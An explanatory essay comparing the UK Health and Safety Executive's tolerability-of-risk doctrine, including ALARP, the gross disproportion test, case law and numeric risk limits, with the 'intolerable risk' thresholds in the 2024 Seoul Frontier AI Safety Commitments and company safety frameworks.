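# The UK tolerability-of-risk doctrine and the "intolerable risk" wording of AI safety commitments

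## The Seoul commitments and the question of where their wording came from

The tolerability of risk is a doctrine of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks arising from work in Great Britain, including risks to the public. HSE sorts risks into three regions (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable), and it also writes of "intolerable risks" that industry must not impose on people. A legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" underlies this scheme. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British government, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their most advanced models would be "deemed intolerable". An obvious explanation is that British officials took the word from British safety law. The drafters may also have taken it from general risk management, where tolerability is a standard term,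 or simply wanted a strong adjective.

HSE first published its method in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) it extended the method to the full range of risks under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. HSE uses "tolerable" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. A tolerable risk is one that society will live with for the sake of some benefit, confident that the risk is worth taking and is being properly controlled. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people would take on without reservation. HSE regards some risks as too high for any benefit to justify, and would rule out an activity that causes them unless changes to the activity reduce the risk. The 1974 Act places the duty to reduce risk on the dutyholder, the person or organisation that creates it. The UK Government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application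 of ALARP and BAT* explains that the nuclear industry's day-to-day term for this requirement is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

The doctrine is still in force. On a web page updated in June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. The general duty also covers AI in the workplace. HSE's (2026) January board minutes record that dutyholders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from using AI. That duty falls on organisations that use AI, whereas the Seoul text concerns the companies that build the most capable models and is not backed by statute.

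### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the UK Government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the sixteen original signatories were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI from France. The British government added four names on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. The news service MLex (2025) reported that these were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up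 Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The companies all signed voluntarily. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty and gives no regulator the power to enforce it. The companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the press release but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

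The only concrete product the companies committed to publish was a safety framework, due by the Paris summit, in which each company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

The substance of the commitments is in eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk, and the last three cover internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

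Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards reduce the risks from foreseeable use and misuse. Where appropriate, they also consider outside evaluations, such as those by their home governments.

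The disputed word, "intolerable", appears in Paragraph II. Companies must set thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system ...". They must check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to one. They must also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The clause does not specify who decides that a risk is intolerable. In practice the company decides, since it writes the framework, although it is supposed to take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

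Under Paragraph III, each company explains how it will choose and apply mitigations, the measures that reduce risk, to keep risks within the thresholds. The paragraph's two examples are changing how the system behaves and protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) against theft.

In Paragraph IV, companies promise to follow a set procedure if a model's risks reach or pass a threshold. Under this procedure, they continue developing and deploying the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all, which is the strongest commitment in the document. In Paragraph V, they promise to keep improving at all of the above, and to contribute to and draw on emerging best practice and international standards.

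Under a note at the end of the Seoul text, companies may define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context, or other relevant factors. The only general condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter condition, that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model.

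By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in November 2025, likewise counted eight companies that had not kept this promise, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's list of missing frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names Inflection AI, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. The remaining two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

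Legislators have meanwhile begun to require what the companies volunteered. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, which obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. These laws create their own duties but do not turn the Seoul text into law, so a company that breaks only its Seoul promise still faces no legal penalty under that text.

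### Frameworks, thresholds and residual risk

Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that the policy had reached version 3.4 by 2026. Frameworks usually consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then" commitments, under which a company applies a stated safeguard if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Amazon's framework, for example, lists "Critical Capability Thresholds" for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the development team has to apply appropriate safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed one.

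Amazon's thresholds are capability thresholds, which means they are defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's framework also contains a capability threshold. A model reaches its "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This definition doesn't include a probability or a number of deaths. It uses the capability as a proxy for the risk, on the reasoning that a model able to do this could lead to severe harm.

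A risk threshold sets the limit directly, as a likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Their hypothetical example for AI is a rule that a system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because risk is what society cares about, but capability thresholds more usable for now, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

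Companies do not always maintain the distinction. Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for limits defined by capability.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about pathogens, the residual risk includes the chance that somebody tricks the model into answering.

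A small calculation shows how these ideas fit together. Anterola and colleagues measure the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the figure with AI and the figure without it. Now take some invented numbers:

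- Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm without AI is $20 million.
- A new model raises the success rate to 5 per cent for anyone who uses it. If every attacker does, expected harm rises to $50 million, so the model adds $30 million.
- The developer restricts access, and only 200 of the 1,000 attempts now have the model's help. Expected harm is 800 × 2% × $1 million plus 200 × 5% × $1 million, or $26 million. The model adds $6 million, and this is the residual risk.

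If the company's risk threshold is $10 million of added harm, the unrestricted model breaches it and the restricted model does not. But if the company instead has a capability threshold, "the model raises attackers' success rate to 5 per cent", the model crosses it with or without the restriction, because limiting access does not change what the model can do.

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments makes further development and deployment depend on residual risks staying "below the thresholds", which makes sense for a risk threshold. But access controls cannot bring a model back below a capability threshold, so a company that uses one must also judge whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that has crossed the threshold. The word "adequately" in paragraph II leaves room for that judgement but does not specify how to make it. This gap affects the nine of twelve frameworks in METR's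 survey that use capability thresholds.

### What "derives from" can mean

The claim that the Seoul wording derives from the British doctrine could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the drafters borrowed from the doctrine, that both texts draw on a common vocabulary, or that the two merely resemble each other.

The Seoul text borrowed from British regulation only if somebody who worked on it knew how HSE or other British regulators used the word "intolerable" and took the word or the idea from them. An early draft that referred to HSE would support this, as would a drafter's recollection, or a feature of the text so peculiar to British practice that coincidence is hard to believe. No known public document contains a drafter's explanation for choosing "intolerable", so the case has to rest on indirect evidence. Britain helped host the summit, which gave its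 officials the opportunity to borrow the wording but doesn't show that they did.

The claim of a common vocabulary is weaker and easier to support. Risk managers in many countries and industries already talk about tolerability. Koessler and colleagues list "tolerability limits" and "risk tolerances" among the established names for risk thresholds, and trace the ALARP framework from the 1974 Act into American nuclear regulation, the American aerospace industry and international shipping. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the three regions as the usual arrangement and HSE's 2001 document as widely used in industry. A risk specialist in California or Seoul could therefore have written "intolerable" in May 2024 without having read any HSE publication. HSE would then be one of the distant sources of the language.

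HSE would rule out an activity whose risks no benefit can justify, unless it can be modified to make the risk tolerable. The AI companies promise to abandon a model if they cannot bring its risks below the threshold. These rules match in outline, but the outline is simple enough for people to arrive at it independently, so the match is poor evidence that the companies' wording was borrowed from HSE. On the day of the announcement, Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head of research, described the same thresholds as "red lines", a phrase that does not come from HSE.

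The drafters could also have taken the word "intolerable" from HSE without adopting the legal duty, in which case the two sets of rules would have little in common despite the borrowing. For anyone who hopes to learn about AI thresholds from nearly four decades of British practice, the resemblance matters more than where the word came from, because HSE's experience is useful only where the two sets of rules work in the same way.

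## "Reasonably practicable" and "grossly disproportionate": the British legal duty

HSE's three regions are based on an older legal duty to reduce risk. The Coal Mines Act 1911 excused mine owners who could prove that a precaution was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, almost forty years before HSE first published its doctrine. The duty applies at every level of risk, so a company whose risks are far below HSE's upper limit still breaks the law if it omits a reasonably practicable precaution.

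### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay with no timber supports, and it fell because a fossilised tree had left a slippery surface inside the clay. The Court of Appeal had to consider whether it was reasonably practicable for the National Coal Board to make the roadway secure.

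According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the advice charity CASCAIDr, the 1911 Act gave mine owners such as the Board an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach.

Lord Justice Asquith set out what such an owner has to prove. He called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", so an owner need not do everything that engineering allows. The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant relative to the sacrifice.

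The word "gross" means that an employer may have to spend more on a safety measure than its benefits are worth. Suppose a guard rail costs £1,500 and would prevent injuries worth £1,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the rail, but Asquith's test probably requires the employer to install it, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. HSE takes this to mean that the greater the risk, the greater the disproportion must be before an employer can refuse a measure, though it accepts that no authoritative case has settled the point.

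### The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974

Parliament used the same phrase in the 1974 Act. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3(1) requires every employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people to risks to their health or safety. A chemical company therefore owes a duty to the families living beside its plant as well as to the employees who operate it.

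An employer can break this law without hurting anyone. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not show that anybody was in danger. But the Act does not cover every risk. Lord Hope said in *R v Chargot* (2008), which the UK Supreme Court later cited with approval, that it covers material risks that any reasonable person would recognise and guard against. He said it is not concerned with "trivial or fanciful" risks and does not aim at an environment free of all risk.

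Breach of these duties is a crime. In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case, but section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the British government described the result as "automatic" criminal liability, subject to a narrowly defined defence. A company that has never compared the cost of a precaution with the risk is therefore in a weak position in court, even if the precaution would have cost too much.

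HSE applies the same tests to the Act's wording and to ALARP, but anyone bringing legal proceedings must use the term in the relevant legislation.

HSE has also had to decide what belongs on each side of Asquith's scale. On the risk side, it expects dutyholders to include reasonably foreseeable causes of harm and to allow for foreseeable human behaviour. They must include outside events they cannot prevent if they can reduce the consequences. They assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who is always at home in the house nearest to the plant, because a calculation based on the actual residents would change whenever somebody moved. They must also assess the system as a whole, because a company could otherwise divide a plant into twenty parts and argue that the risk from each was too small to justify any spending.

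In calculating the sacrifice a measure requires, a company may count the costs of installing, running and maintaining it, along with any production lost as a direct result. The company must subtract any savings the measure brings. HSE disregards a company's size and finances when it judges whether a measure is reasonably practicable, because it wants the same standard to apply to every competitor. The British government told the European Court of Justice that British courts also disregard the employer's financial position.

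Some precautions protect one group at the expense of another. If a factory installs fans that blow toxic fumes away from its workers and into the street, the hazard is the same, so the company must subtract the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers. Where a precaution creates a different hazard, HSE treats that hazard separately. A builder who puts up screens to protect passers-by from falling objects must also control the risk that scaffolders fall while fitting them. If the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to passers-by after the builder had properly controlled both, the builder should not put up the screens.

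### Good practice first, calculation second

Inspectors usually compare what a company does with "relevant good practice" and seldom carry out Asquith's computation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a company applies them appropriately to the case in question. They may come from HSE's own guidance, British or international standards, or a trade body. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a company is on trial and has not followed the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way.

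Good practice can replace the calculation because HSE weighs the risks, the costs and the technical possibilities before it recognises a standard. A company that follows the standard does not normally need to repeat that assessment, but it still bears the legal duty. If it uses a different method, it must satisfy HSE that the method controls the risk at least as well as the standard does.

HSE warns that a practice can be universal in an industry and still fall short of the law. A few employers may do more than the law requires. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce that higher standard on others until HSE has assessed it and recognised it as good practice. HSE is stricter about new facilities, which it expects to be no riskier than the best existing ones that do the same job. An old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding equipment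 to it can cost more, create risks during installation and bring benefits for fewer years.

This method works less well where good practice does not cover all the risks. A new technology may have no recognised standards. In a large chemical plant, each component may meet its own standard while the combination creates risks that no standard covers. HSE says in its *Expert guidance on risk management* that it wrote its ALARP guidance for situations like these, where the activity is unusual or a disaster is possible.

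In these situations, a company should follow whatever good practice exists and then ask whether anything else would reduce the risk. If so, HSE presumes that the company will do it. The company may refuse only if it shows from first principles that the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Many of these comparisons need no arithmetic. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

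The order in which a company considers its options also affects the result. For new designs, HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* recommends starting with the safest workable option and moving to the next safest only if the company can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. The company must therefore justify each step down in safety, whereas if it started with the cheapest design, it would tend to ask whether each improvement was worth the money. If several options are reasonably practicable, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, and HSE cannot accept a less safe option merely because it is much cheaper.

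Formal cost-benefit analysis is for the remaining cases, where a lot is at stake and the answer is unclear. Even then, HSE does not accept it as a company's only argument.

### How much must a chemical plant spend?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical process that could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 40 permanently, 100 seriously and 200 slightly. The estimated frequency of such an explosion is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant is expected to operate for 25 years. HSE calculates how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

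For each type of harm, the expected benefit of removing the risk is:

number of people × value of preventing one case × yearly frequency × years of operation

The values are averages for Britain in 2003. They cover the human cost, lost output and medical costs.

| Harm prevented | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
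| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

The total is small for an accident that would kill 20 people. On these values, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm, but it has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life.

HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit that it would not call grossly disproportionate. It thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely for this plant, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company must justify using a smaller factor. At a factor of 10, it would have to adopt a £60,000 measure, which costs about 6.5 times the benefit, but could refuse a £500,000 measure, which costs about 54 times the benefit. If a measure only halved the frequency of the explosion,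 the benefit and the spending limit would also halve, to about £4,600 and £46,000.

The factor of 10 goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987, where HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. HSE's nuclear inspectors later took these figures as their starting point, and its directorate for hazardous installations used similar ones. HSE has never adopted a formula that converts a given level of risk into a factor.

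HSE believes that companies should also consider how many people a single accident could kill when they judge disproportion. It reasons that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. The courts have given no guidance on this.

All these results depend on the estimated frequency, which is the least certain number in the calculation. *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, an older HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, warns that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the explosion were ten times as likely as estimated, the spending limit would rise from £93,000 to about £930,000.

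HSE therefore expects companies to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions. If a measure costs £150,000, about 16 times the benefit, the company appears entitled to refuse it. But if the true frequency is three times the estimate, the cost is only about 5.4 times the benefit and the company has to pay. HSE notes that some inputs can vary by a factor of three or more, and that a company does not have a compelling case for refusing if its costs exceed the limit by less than this margin.

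The simple version of the calculation also leaves out the timing of costs and benefits. Economists usually discount future sums, giving them less weight than present ones. HSE's 2003 discount rates were at least 3.5 per cent a year for costs and at most 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer. At these rates, a safety benefit 25 years away keeps about 69 per cent of its value, while a cost due in the same year keeps about 42 per cent. Discounting can therefore strengthen the case for a measure whose main costs lie in the future.

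The 2003 values are too old to use for a real decision today. In January 2026, for example, the pipeline industry updated the value of preventing a death in its guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*.

### Is the test too vague?

Even after extensive analysis, a company may still not know when a cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate to the risk, and HSE's own figures do not provide a definite threshold.

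In the chemical plant example, HSE treats 10 as about the highest factor it would expect. But in its note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE gives "at least 10" as the factor for risks at the upper limit of what is tolerable. The standard can also change with public opinion. HSE warned in the same note that after a major accident, a company might have to adopt a measure that had seemed grossly disproportionate before.

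HSE replies that the flexibility is deliberate. A general duty lets each company choose the method that suits it, and good practice supplies the detail the statute leaves out. The owner of an ordinary workshop can look up which guard a machine needs without deciding what "gross" means. The burden of proof also helps, because it means that a company in doubt should take the precaution.

Relying on good practice works well for familiar hazards but less well for new technologies, where there may be no established practice to follow and risk estimates are least reliable. HSE advises caution in such cases. When the uncertainty is large, or the worst accident could kill many people, it expects companies to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This advice favours taking more precautions but does not define how many are enough.

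### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission objected that the British duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what was reasonably practicable. The Commission first complained formally in 1997 and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in 2005 (Case C-127/05).

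The Commission accepted that no workplace can be free of risk. It argued that an employer should remain responsible for any harmful event at work, except for unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control and exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. British law also excused an employer who could show that prevention would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble. The Commission thought this brought cost into the decision, although the directive's preamble said that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations".

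The British government replied that the directive required employers to provide a safe workplace and left each country to decide who should be liable after an accident. It added that criminal penalties deter employers better than compensation, which they can insure against, and that Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in Europe.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive did not oblige countries to make employers liable without fault. It also found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what duty the directive imposed, and so had not shown that the British wording fell short of it.

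HSE announced the result under the headline *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), which overstated the ruling. The judges decided that the Commission had failed to prove its case, but they did not endorse the gross disproportion test. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, also recommended dismissal but had doubts about the defence that British law gives employers. McDonald, in *Being reasonable*, an article for lawyers, suggested that the dispute might not be over, given Mengozzi's opinion.

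Trade unionists had a more practical complaint, which ETUI-REHS, a European trade-union research institute, illustrated with a case in which the choice and position of towers on a work site had created a serious danger of electrocution. The workers did not follow their instructions. The court did not ask why, and decided that the employer had done all that was reasonably practicable because it could not have foreseen how those particular workers would act. Under HSE's present guidance, however, designers should remove a hazard where they can before relying on people to avoid it. But guidance does not bind a court, and the case shows that the defence can be wider in practice than the British government suggested.

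### "An unjustified gloss"

The opposite objection is that the test requires more than Parliament did. The 1974 Act contains the words "reasonably practicable" but not "gross", which comes from Asquith.

The Supreme Court considered the point in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case about knitting industry employees in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost hearing through noise at work before 1990. The court allowed the employers' appeal by three votes to two. In paragraph 84, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute requires an employer "simply to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable".

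The remark carries weight because it comes from a judge in the majority in the country's highest court. It is less clear how far it applies to the 1974 Act, since *Baker* was a civil claim under the Factories Act 1961. Lord Mance also left the burden of proof with the employer. Defenders of the older test can also argue that Parliament chose "reasonably practicable" for the 1974 Act twenty-five years after Asquith had interpreted it, and could have used different words if it had wanted a different meaning.

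HSE's guidance to inspectors on cost-benefit analysis, updated in April 2023, still allows a company to rule out a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate. The debate has since moved from the courts to government. Nail (2025) reported in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that a nuclear taskforce had proposed replacing the test with one of proportionality, a change his own law firm had argued for.

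Removing the word "grossly" could greatly reduce what companies must spend on safety. If they had to spend only as much as a measure was worth, the limit for the chemical plant would fall from about £93,000 to £9,283. A proportionality test could still give extra weight to serious risks, so the limit might not fall that far, but companies would have more room to argue for a low factor.

### Using the calculation to remove safeguards

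A company may also use cost-benefit analysis to support a request to remove an existing safeguard, by calculating that the safeguard costs far more than the harm it prevents.

HSE restricts how companies use cost-benefit analysis. A company cannot use it to argue against relevant good practice unless it shows unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective. The analysis must also start from the present situation, which makes removing a safety measure harder to justify than declining to install one. Suppose the chemical plant already has a protective system that removes the risk of explosion, and that it cost £150,000 to install and costs £200 a year to run. The installation money is already spent, so switching the system off would save only £5,000 over 25 years. That is less than the £9,283 benefit of keeping it, so the company could not justify removing the system, even though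 it might once have been able to justify not buying it.

HSE accepts that a company may relax its controls if new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than scientists believed, as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. A company that has voluntarily gone beyond good practice may also return to it. For major hazards, HSE expects such relaxations to be exceptional.

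Above a certain level, HSE considers a risk intolerable and does not allow a company to use cost-benefit analysis to justify it, however much reducing the risk would cost.

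## Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable: the three regions and their numbers

HSE's upper limit on risk goes back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought public opinion should underlie any evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how the authorities regulated nuclear safety.

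The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). In the 1992 revision, HSE recalled that the word "tolerable" had been new in this setting. Until then, experts had mostly discussed industrial risks among themselves. Many of them thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public, and others said openly that people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE wrote for the general public instead. It held that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable, and should have the best technical advice available when they do.

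Michael Barnes QC examined the 1988 edition at the next big nuclear inquiry, on Hinkley Point C. He accepted most of it but proposed stricter figures for workers and the public, which HSE considered in the 1992 revision. By then HSE was also applying the approach to other major industrial hazards, and in 2001 it published the general version, *Reducing risks, protecting people*. More than 150 people and organisations had commented on a draft, most of them favourably. HSE stressed that it was explaining how it made its own decisions as a regulator, and that companies copying the method should allow for their different position.

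### The three regions

HSE draws the scale as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top. An activity's position depends on the risk to individuals and on "societal concerns", the wider worry a hazard causes, for example because it threatens children or could kill many people at once.

HSE regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits. In 1992 it wrote that, for the more serious risks, employers must meet the basic standard even if the cost would put them out of business.

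The middle region contains tolerable risks, which people put up with for benefits such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity. HSE attaches three conditions to these risks. First, the risk must be properly assessed, using the best available scientific evidence or, where evidence is lacking, the best scientific advice. Second, the company must keep the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. Third, it must review the risk periodically, because new knowledge or a new technique may make it practicable to reduce the risk further.

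The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, which are about as small as the risks people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for further action on them, but the legal duty still applies.

These conditions explain why HSE does not treat "tolerable" as a synonym for "acceptable". A person who tolerates a risk doesn't regard it as negligible, and they expect somebody to keep watching it and reduce it further where possible. A company that has brought a risk just below the upper limit has therefore met only the minimum. HSE expects the controls to bring the risk to the bottom of the tolerable region or below.

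The scale combines three ways of regulating risk that HSE considered unsatisfactory on their own:

- An equity-based rule sets a maximum risk for everybody. Used alone, it tends to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.
- A utility-based rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. It sets no upper limit, so in principle a company could expose somebody to any level of risk if reducing it cost enough.
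- A technology-based rule requires the best available equipment everywhere. HSE's example is a furniture factory that would have to be as clean as a factory making medicines.

HSE uses technical standards across the whole scale, the equity rule mainly at the top, and the cost comparison mainly in the middle and at the bottom. The gross disproportion test therefore does not apply above the upper limit.

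### How HSE chose the limits for individuals

For the risk of death, HSE gives these yearly figures:

| Person at risk | Boundary between unacceptable and tolerable | Boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE based the workers' limit on the risks British workers already ran. It found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers were near this level, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was just about tolerable for a large part of a working life.

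This argument shows only that workers put up with these risks, not that they should. A roofer may have had few other jobs to choose from. HSE also admitted that gaps in the statistics made the risks to these groups hard to estimate.

Barnes suggested a further limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a nuclear plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on which workers the company counts. A plant could lower its average by including office staff who never go near the radiation, without making anybody safer. HSE thought the average was useful only as a check for managers.

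HSE judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter. People living near a plant do not choose its risk as a rock climber does, and HSE observed that people want imposed risks to be very low compared with those they choose to take. HSE compared the resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 a year with the average risk of dying in a road accident, which was roughly the same in the early 1990s.

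Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near Hinkley Point C. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in every industry and adopted Barnes's figure as a "benchmark" for new nuclear power stations, meaning a level that modern designs can achieve. New plants should generally meet it, but an older plant that misses it may still be tolerable.

HSE based the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, on a comparison with the other risks people face. It put the background risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so a risk of 1 in a million increases it by one ten-thousandth. HSE compared a chance of 1 in a million to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. The yearly risk of electrocution at home was also about 1 in a million in 1992, and it did not deter people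 from using electricity.

The round numbers make comparisons between kinds of death look more exact than they are. HSE counted an immediate death, such as one from a roof fall, the same as a death from radiation-induced cancer, which usually appears decades after exposure. It acknowledged that this made radiation look worse than it otherwise would.

The upper limits seldom affect a real decision, because most industries are far below them. The 2001 document reports that in 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 388,565 in services. Even the average miner's risk was less than a tenth of the limit, though some workers in each industry face a much higher risk than the average. HSE explained that it derived the limits from activities whose risks are especially hard to control.

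HSE also presents all these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense. In the late 1990s, the risk of death from gas across the whole population was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks. Their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than the average, and people objected to landlords endangering them to save money.

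### An accident that kills fifty people

Limits on individual risk do not distinguish between a hazard that kills people one at a time and one that could kill hundreds at once. HSE says society is more averse to the single large accident partly because it disrupts a region and raises questions about who was responsible.

In 1992 HSE described an ideal way to measure such a risk. Analysts would put a money value on deaths, destroyed property, and political and social disruption, multiply each by its probability, and add the results to get the "total detriment". Society could then compare this sum with the activity's benefits. HSE could not carry out the calculation because nobody had agreed values for most of these things, so it turned to large risks that the country already lived with.

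Its main example was Canvey Island, a populated area on the Thames with several oil, gas and chemical installations. After a long HSE study led the companies there to improve their safety, HSE estimated the chance of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. It also considered the Thames Barrier, which was specified to keep the chance of a tide flowing over the top below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from these cases that society would tolerate a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 a year for a major disaster it could hardly avoid, and would want 1 in 5,000 or lower where possible. Society might reasonably demand a still lower risk for nuclear power, where the country had more choice.

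In the 2001 document, HSE proposed a more precise criterion. It would regard the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at a single industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This frequency again covers the whole site. HSE again based the criterion on Canvey Island, noting that Parliament had discussed the reports and that ministers had judged the reduced risk "just tolerable".

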